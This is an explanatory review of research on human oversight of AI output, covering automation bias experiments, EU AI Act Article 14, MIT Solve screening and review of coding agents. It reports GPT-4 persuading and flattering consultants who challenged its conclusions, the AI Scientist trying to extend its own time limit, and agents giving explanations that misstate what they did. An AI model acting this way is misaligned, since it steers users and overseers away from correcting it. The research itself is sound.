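Written reasons are easier to follow than a heatmap, but they can also persuade. *AI Consilium* cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though those explanations contained important errors. The radiologists may have had a similar problem. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was flawed, they agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was correct. They may have judged the diagnosis from the scans and paid less attention to the reasoning than Spitzer and colleagues suppose.

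### Citations that seem to support an answer

A doctor can check a citation more directly than a chain of reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 doctors in dermatology. Each doctor first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

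The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

Doctors were much more likely to follow CORA when they judged a citation supportive, even when CORA was wrong. When their own answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's 76.9% of the time if they judged a citation supportive, and 34.0% if they didn't. When their own answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases where they judged a citation supportive, compared with 23 of 25 where they didn't.

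Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused the switches. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated the sources as more supportive, despite instructions to rate the support separately from the answer. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. Still, a genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer, as the café owner's lease does when someone quotes only the part about ninety days' notice.

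## Experiments in teaching users to interpret suggestions

Explanations, lists and citations give a reviewer more information about the question. Other measures help the reviewer decide how to treat the answer. A product can warn that the answer may be wrong, an employer can train staff in how language models fail, and an extra step can make people think before they accept the answer. In experiments, these measures have often made people more cautious but have seldom made them clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

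### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three kinds of help in a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time.

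One group saw GPT-4o's recommendation with a short explanation. The other groups saw an altered version:

- **Disclaimer:** The same advice ended with a fixed reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** Words to which the model had given a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and words between 37% and 61% in pink.
- **Hidden answer:** GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it. For the jars, the researchers cut the last step of its calculation, so people had to do the sum themselves.

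The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. Switching from one wrong answer to another counts here as accepting wrong advice, though the stricter two-step definition of overreliance would exclude it. The last two columns are calculated with the usual formulas.

| Help | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
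|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and hidden answers both led people to accept wrong advice significantly less often. They also seem to have led people to accept correct advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, highlighting would lead to more correct decisions about advice only when more than about 44% of the advice that people disagreed with was wrong. For hidden answers, the figure is about 30%.

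Highlighting probably had this drawback because it gave people a reason to doubt the advice without showing them where it was wrong. A model may give a word a low probability just because another word would have done as well. In the café owner's case, "after ninety days" and "following ninety days' notice" mean much the same, but the choice between them could turn a word red, while the wrong conclusion that ninety days is enough might not be coloured. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the program chose the words, and they note that earlier research had better results from highlighting words that people were likely to edit.

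Hidden answers had a different drawback. People who didn't want to work out what GPT-4o was recommending could keep their first answer, even if the advice was better.

Only the disclaimer appeared to reduce both overreliance and underreliance. It significantly improved the researchers' main measure, which divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. But the p-value was 0.04, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the result is based on two logic questions. No group was significantly more accurate than the group without help. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. Accuracy would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

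The jars allowed a finer measure, because people could move part of the way towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and changes to 400 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In the next table, advice counts as helpful if it would have improved the person's first guess, and as harmful otherwise.

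| Help | Moved at all towards helpful advice | Moved at all towards harmful advice | Fully adopted helpful advice | Fully adopted harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 85% | 47% | 32% |
| Disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 39% | 21% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 93% | 77% | 30% | 23% |
| Hidden answer | 67% | 57% | 34% | 33% |

With highlighting, nearly everyone still moved towards helpful advice, but significantly fewer people adopted it in full. Hidden answers made many people ignore the advice altogether, including advice that would have helped them. No kind of help, including the disclaimer, significantly improved the balance between using helpful advice and using harmful advice.

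Fok and Weld's theory may explain why the disclaimer worked better on the logic questions. The researchers had asked people not to consult outside sources, so they could "verify" the advice only by going back over the material. Doing so could expose a mistake in a logic question, but not in an estimate of the number of beans in a photographed jar, because many of the beans are hidden. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the length of the advice.

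The disclaimer also added the least time of any kind of help, almost none. Highlighting slowed people down, and when answers were hidden, people spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice, relative to the time they took on their first guess. People rated the ordinary advice best. Those who saw highlighting rated the advice significantly less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

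That loss of confidence didn't mean people knew when to be unsure. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had made the wrong choice about the advice than after the right one. The disclaimer did somewhat better here too, because with it, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

Each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same sentence hundreds of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing it.

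### Training before use

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

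| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

These scores appear to average all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

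Doctors believing errors may explain only part of the loss. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases, so the group shown errors also missed out on useful help. A third group with no AI would have shown how many of these diagnoses doctors get wrong on their own.

The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors that ended in May 2025, also enrolled only trained doctors. A test of the training would give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice, then count the errors they caught and the right answers they rejected.

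Some newer courses combine a lecture with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a talk on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. Practice might teach students where a model tends to fail, rather than just that it sometimes does, so they could concentrate their checks there.

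Doctors can also get such guidance case by case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors diagnosed six patients and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and for them each recommendation came with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings by three models from different families.

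Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. Unlike a standing disclaimer, a light that changes from case to case can draw attention to a particular answer. It also doesn't depend on guessing the user's trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason's arguments did. But the overall score doesn't show how often doctors caught errors or how often they rejected correct advice, and the trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the lights separately.

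The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. Researchers wrote those errors, so other models weren't especially likely to make them. But leading models make many of the same mistakes, so three of them could give a wrong answer a green light.

### Deciding first

Some designs try to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called these cognitive forcing functions and studied several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that makes people decide for themselves before the advice appears. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that encouraging deliberation can reduce overreliance, even though people rate such designs less favourably.

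Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered the logic questions before seeing any advice. The group with no other help still accepted 56% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answers. They might have accepted even more without answering first, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step. In Everett and colleagues' trial, whether clinicians decided before or after seeing advice made little difference to their accuracy.

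Berger and colleagues' data suggest that deciding first can also lead to underreliance, so the step is most useful when the reviewer is at least as good as the model at the task.

It also takes effort, since the reviewer has to do the work before getting any help with it. A solicitor can read the café owner's lease and note an answer in a few minutes, but the owner, who asked a chatbot because they couldn't understand the clause, may have no answer to note.

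### Explanations as questions

An easier way to prompt thought is to turn the explanation into a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) that people judged the logic of claims better with such questions than with explanations that stated the reasons. For the lease, a chatbot might ask, "If notice can't expire before the end of the Initial Term, what is the earliest date you could leave?" The owner would then have to look up the length of the term and work out the date.

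That question works because it directs the owner to the part of the contract that determines the answer. A chatbot that had missed the Initial Term would ask about something else, perhaps how many days' notice the clause requires, and the owner would reach the wrong answer even though their reasoning was sound. The method is safest when someone who knows the subject has written a checklist of questions beforehand.

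### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask another kind of question, about what the user wants, before they answer. Zheng and colleagues tested how these questions affect checking. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip, buying a car or choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements always on the screen. Half got the assistant's plan straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

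Every plan covered three topics, each with one firm requirement. For each person, one plan met all the requirements and two broke one of them. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed plan would respect the user's wish to install it themselves but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Anyone could catch the error by comparing the plan with the list of requirements.

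The researchers chose this type of error after a pilot with 21 people. Six of them spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a fact that contradicted the plan's sources.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Acceptance bias, c | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
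| Average time judging it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and flawed plans, but barely changed how well they told the two apart. The d′ values are only rough measures of this ability, because people could also reject a correct plan that didn't suit them. The plans did suit people better after the questions, with requests for changes based on personal preference falling from 19% of plans to 11%. This better fit is a good reason to accept more of the correct plans, but it doesn't justify accepting more of the flawed ones.

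People who had answered questions were more likely to miss an error if it was in a topic the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of the plans without changes when the error was in a covered topic, compared with 43% when it was in the remaining topic. In their written requests for changes, they identified 23% of the errors in covered topics and 37% of those in the remaining topic. People who got no questions identified 38%, so most of the harm seems to have been limited to the covered topics.

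One reason may be that people consider a topic settled once the assistant has asked about it and used their reply. Another is that people look less critically at a recommendation that follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because in every plan the assistant both asked about the topic and followed the preference. Familiarity with the options might also explain some of the faster reading, but not why people felt less need to double-check.

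Clarifying questions didn't annoy people, unlike highlighting or hidden answers. People rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness and mostly said that answering them didn't take much effort. They were also more satisfied with the assistant than people who got no questions, though the two groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly. So a survey of satisfaction or trust would not have shown that the people who got questions accepted more errors.

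Reviewers should check separately whether an answer fits the user's stated preferences and whether it meets their requirements. If the chatbot asks whether the café owner would rather give notice by post or by email, and drafts the notice accordingly, the draft can still contain the wrong date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could follow an answer with a question that prompts users to compare it with their requirements, but they did not test this.

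### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require some of the help that these experiments tested. It concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and border control, and would not normally cover a café owner asking a chatbot about a lease.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

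Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission had proposed changes in November 2025, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in the second.

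According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready.

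The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had studied how to evaluate a model's output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a vague suspicion helps little. At the end of their study, they explained each planted error and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific error had kept the flawed part of the plan in 24% of cases, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, but the gap between 24% and 90% is large.

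Tools for interpreting output can also fall short. Highlighting made people more hesitant but did not clearly make them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Being able to override a system gives little protection by itself, since participants in all of these experiments were free to reject the advice and often followed it when it was wrong.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider could measure how many overseers catch by planting known errors among real outputs, at a realistic rate, and counting how many they reject. It could also count the correct outputs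 they reject by mistake.

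## Field experiments and observation at work

In most experiments so far, researchers chose questions with known answers and paid people to judge them. At work, a reviewer may have to decide without an answer key whether a proposal is good enough, question a model over a long conversation, or check an analysis that an AI system planned and ran by itself. Researchers have studied all three situations, but with less data on which errors people caught.

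### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups that tackle social problems. Its staff reject about half of the applications before outside reviewers see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this first screening, using 48 applications to a 2024 competition on access to health care.

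A proposal has to meet five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The product has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the question the competition set.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough that an outside reviewer should spend time on it.

After interviewing staff, the researchers classed the first and last criteria as subjective and the other three as objective. GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, writing about 200 words of reasoning and then giving a probability that the proposal met it. The researchers required at least 75% on all five and instructed GPT-4 to pass only proposals that clearly qualified. This made it strict, and it recommended passing only 20 of the 48 proposals.

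The 228 screeners were 72 people with experience of MIT Solve, 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Each screened 10 to 30 proposals, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Everyone worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with its rationale. All the screeners could read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so even those without a recommendation had some help from AI.

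Together they made 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often a decision matched GPT-4's recommendation, including when the screener had not seen it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion (11 proposals) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion (17 proposals) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

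Rationales made people about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to reject on subjective grounds, but did not significantly change how often they followed the other recommendations. Experience did not reduce this effect, which the researchers estimated at 14 points among people who knew MIT Solve and 11 among the rest.

One possible reason is that screeners could check the objective criteria themselves. An application states what stage the product has reached, so a screener who sees "not yet a prototype" can look it up without reading GPT-4's argument. Nothing in the application settles whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so a persuasive argument may have more influence there, as in the laboratory experiments where people couldn't verify an explanation. Another, simpler possibility is that the recommendation alone had already raised agreement on objective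 rejections to 82%, so a rationale had less room to raise it.

### Whether the decisions were better

To find out whether the extra agreement with GPT-4 improved screening, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the proposals separately. Each judge scored a random six of the 48 for fit with the competition, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. The next table, summed from the published regression estimates, shows how much higher the judges rated the proposals that screeners passed than the ones they rejected, so a larger number means better screening.

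| Judges' rating | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners who saw recommendations separated good proposals from weak ones better than screeners who didn't. The figures hardly support Lane and colleagues' further claim that recommendations alone worked better than recommendations with rationales. The advantage is at most 0.07 points, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, and recommendations with rationales did better on feasibility.

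The researchers have revised the paper several times since Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) presented a version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, at a conference, and their account of quality has changed. In the abstract of a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screening was better with either kind of AI help than without AI, and that rationales brought "no quality improvements" over recommendations alone, which fits the table.

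The newest version seems less favourable to rationales. Its abstract, printed in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* for a November 2026 talk, says the researchers compared decisions with "an independent expert benchmark". Four experts provided that benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the paper as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions when measured against the benchmark, but rationales did not. People who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

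A change in the outcome measure could account for much of the difference between versions. The judges' ratings measure the average quality of the proposals that passed, while the expert benchmark classifies each decision as right or wrong. Okoone says that rationales reduced the number of weak proposals passed but increased the number of strong ones rejected. These two changes would partly cancel out in a count of correct decisions.

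Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If rejecting a promising start-up does as much harm as sending a weak one to the next round, rationales help only if more than half of the extra rejections they produce are right. If it does three times as much harm, more than three quarters have to be right.

According to all the versions, adding rationales to recommendations made people more compliant but did not improve their decisions. It is less certain that rationales made decisions worse. Okoone says that adding one "removed that improvement", but in the sentence Wright quotes from the paper, the finding is only that rationales did not improve quality. Both articles also describe all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, but nearly half were undergraduates taking part for course credit.

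### What the mouse clicks show

One finding in the earlier version seems to contradict the newest version. The researchers recorded screeners' mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions and treated more clicks as a sign of closer engagement. They report that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, more engaged screeners were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. In the newest version, as quoted by Wright, the researchers say instead that rationales suppress "productive overrides", cases where someone rightly overrules the AI.

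The published regression removes most of the contradiction. For these objective rejections, it estimates how the share of proposals passed changed when the number of clicks rose by a factor of about 2.7:

- With no recommendation, the share fell by 39 percentage points.
- With a recommendation alone, it fell by 22 points.
- With a recommendation and rationale, it fell by 11 points.

Passing a proposal that GPT-4 recommended rejecting counts as an override. People who clicked more therefore overrode GPT-4 less often in both groups that saw its advice. The rationale only weakened the link between clicking more and passing fewer of these proposals, which was much stronger among people working without advice. Lane and colleagues describe this smaller decrease as an increase. They also interpret their estimates as changes in odds, although their model estimates changes in percentage points.

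Even the corrected figures don't show that looking more closely changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not assign people to click more. Someone may click a lot because they are reading carefully, because they have already found a fault and want to confirm it, or because they can't find the right tab.

The time available may matter more than clicks. Five rationales of about 200 words each, one per criterion, take about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Screeners had two and a half minutes for the whole decision, and those with rationales took no longer than the others, so they must have skimmed the rationales, the application or both. The experiment therefore shows how rationales affect hurried reviewers, who are fairly common at work. People with time to compare each reason with the application might do better.

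Several MIT Solve staff suggested in interviews that screeners should form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. That would have taken more time, and the researchers did not test it.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

MIT Solve later put a screening tool into regular use. Its report *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the tool sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff decided only on the "To Review" applications and rejected most of them, from 59% in the economic competition to 73% in the health competition.

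Staff also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or rejected without them, and agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have rejected, an error that a later round can correct. In the other two, it had rejected an application that staff would have passed, though on a second look they decided that one of these rejections was correct.

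The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. For 53% of the applications that both the tool and the staff rejected, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. The most common mistakes were about how well the idea fitted the competition and how it used technology, two of the criteria that Lane and colleagues called objective. Staff judged 63% of the tool's longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided not to send them yet.

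A faulty reason therefore doesn't prove that the decision is wrong, as with the flawed reasoning traces in *GRACE*. One or two wrongful rejections are too few to show whether a faulty reason is even a useful warning. The reasons also matter to applicants in their own right, because an applicant who receives the wrong reason may fix the wrong thing.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

MIT Solve's screeners could read GPT-4's rationale but could not reply to it. Most chatbot users can reply, and asking the chatbot to justify or recheck an answer is probably the easiest way to check it. A study at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, looked at what happened when staff did this.

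The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh reports that the researchers followed 72 people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, in a set of 4,339 prompts. Some asked for clarification or justification, and others pointed out inconsistencies.

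GPT-4 mostly defended its first conclusion, and its replies escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other material that supported the recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, its replies offered apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of arguments about its own credibility, the logic of its case and its rapport with the user.

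The researchers sorted these replies by the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's account of rhetoric:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | Why it could mislead a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Displayed its calculations, called its errors minor, or blamed missing data from the user | A visible calculation looks careful even if it starts from a wrong figure |
| Logic (logos) | Gave precise figures and reframed the comparison to suit its conclusion | Weak or disputed figures can look like new evidence |
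| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the user's wording, agreed with their points and wrote of what "we" should do | Agreement in tone can hide that the recommendation hasn't changed |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also reports that GPT-4 gave some users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. By the cost-benefit account, this makes checking harder, because a consultant who doubts one figure and receives a page of new ones has more to check.

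Reports give different numbers of participants. The summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Stackpole (2026) mentions 244 consultants, not 72. Most likely, 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to validate the output. The total of 4,339 prompts supports this explanation, because it would average about 18 per person for 244 people, which is more believable for one business case than about 60 per person for 72. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way the researchers counted as validation.

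### What the conversations cannot show

GPT-4 often answered a challenge with more argument, but the logs don't show whether the argument persuaded the consultants. Similarly, labeling a reply as flattering doesn't show whether the flattery changed the consultant's decision. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to give some consultants neutral replies, or have some check the same figures in a spreadsheet, and then compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepted.

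Some of the escalation from statistics to flattery could instead reflect which consultants kept questioning GPT-4. Those who were satisfied with its first defence stopped asking, so the later replies come only from conversations where someone was still unhappy. Those people may have asked sharper questions or sounded more annoyed, and a model might well apologise more to an annoyed user.

A good adviser should defend a right answer against a bad objection, but a model can also be too quick to agree with the user. Lane and colleagues list this tendency, called sycophancy, among the hazards of written rationales. Doctors who asked Google's AMIE follow-up questions noticed something like it.

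A reviewer needs to know whether the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer replies "Are you sure?" to every answer. The table compares three invented models.

| Model's habit | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Errors among changed answers | Errors among unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | none changed | 20% |
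| Changes half, right or wrong | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Changes mostly wrong ones | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% |

In the last two columns, "errors" refers to the original answers. The reviewer learns nothing from challenging the stubborn model or the compliant one. The third model's reaction is informative, but 8 of the 20 answers it changes were originally right.

The consultants' study does not give these two rates, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Developers have since changed how models respond to criticism, so a current model might defend its answers less or give way too readily. A reviewer can test this by challenging a few answers known to be right and a few known to be wrong, using the same words each time.

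A specific challenge is safer than a general one because the reviewer can check the reply. If the café owner types "Are you sure?", the chatbot may repeat that ninety days' notice is enough, or it may change its answer for no good reason. If the owner asks which lease terms cover the end of the Initial Term, the reply has to cite wording that the owner can look for in the lease.

Walsh reports similar advice from the researchers, who suggest checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral, academic replies, and using separate "judge agents" to look for faults in a model's output. The researchers had not tested whether any of these measures helps people catch more errors, and a judge built on a similar model may make the same mistake.

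### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal from the user, breaks it into steps and carries them out with software tools. It may write code, run it, hit an error and change its plan before anyone sees a result. The reviewer then has to judge the steps the agent took as well as its answer.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They examine the output, the records of what the agent did and any failures after each run, rather than watching the agents continuously.

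In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, so anyone checking only the output would have accepted them. But when the team reviewed the agent's method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

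An agent that looks only at the second fly can report the correct group average by luck. For example, if three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, the average is 10, and so is the second fly's speed. If the third fly moves at 20 instead, the average rises to 12, but the agent still reports 10.

A reviewer can't find this error by checking the final number, or by comparing repeated runs if the agent picks the same fly each time. A written plan might not reveal it either, because "Average each fly, then average the group" would look right. The reviewer would have to read the code or the record of the run to see that the agent had skipped a step.

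### Quick checks and what they miss

Reading the whole record is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably answer the question sooner.

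The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, used a check that took much less work for another task. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the agent has probably used the wrong data, and there is no point in reading further.

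A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a line at 20 millimetres a second separating planted (below) from swinging (above). Ryo could see at a glance whether the agent had applied this rule, although more sophisticated methods could use the fly's posture or neighbouring frames. The plot also marked when the fly was walking, since the labels are meaningless while a fly is still or grooming itself.

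These plots are explanations that a reviewer can read in seconds and verify, like the route drawn through a maze. But they reveal only some mistakes. Ryo described an error that can arise when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If the agent overlooks the difference, it shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate, and the plot looks plausible.

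Someone who knows about this error can check for it, for instance by finding a frame where a leg has just left the ground and comparing its label with the video. Looking at the plot for longer is unlikely to reveal the error to someone who doesn't know about it.

Passi and Singh are sceptical about asking the agent to explain its work afterwards. These explanations can differ from what the agent did in ways that are hard to detect, and they get longer as the work gets more complex. An agent that used one fly to represent the group could easily describe the result as a group average. The code that calculated the figure is better evidence for a reviewer who can read it.

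### Stepping in before the end

People need to catch some failures while the agent is still working. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs its own experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only a finished experiment might never learn that the system had tried to change the limit.

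Many products therefore show users the agent's plan, a running log of its actions, or a request for approval before an important step. Passi and Singh argue that companies have found it easier to add a pause button or an approval prompt than to show people when they need one. Logs move quickly, plans change during the run, and someone asked to approve the seventh step may not remember the third. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few warning signs suited to the task, as Ryo's plots did, and limiting the agent's tools, files and budget before it starts.

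If the café owner let an agent write and send the notice to the leasing company, an approval prompt that read only "Send email?" would add little protection. A prompt that showed the proposed end date next to the contract's definition of the Initial Term would let the owner compare the two. But the owner would still have to read it, and Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent with agents that usually work well.

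Their evidence is a set of detailed cases without a count of errors caught and missed, so it can't show how often reviewers would notice a skipped step or a shifted label. Unlike most reviewers, the laboratory's team had designed the tasks, knew roughly what the results should be, and was looking for failures. An employee who receives an agent's analysis of new data may have no expected result to compare it with and no time set aside to read the code. Passi and Singh say employers should hold people responsible for an agent's work only if they also give those people the time, training and authority to check it.
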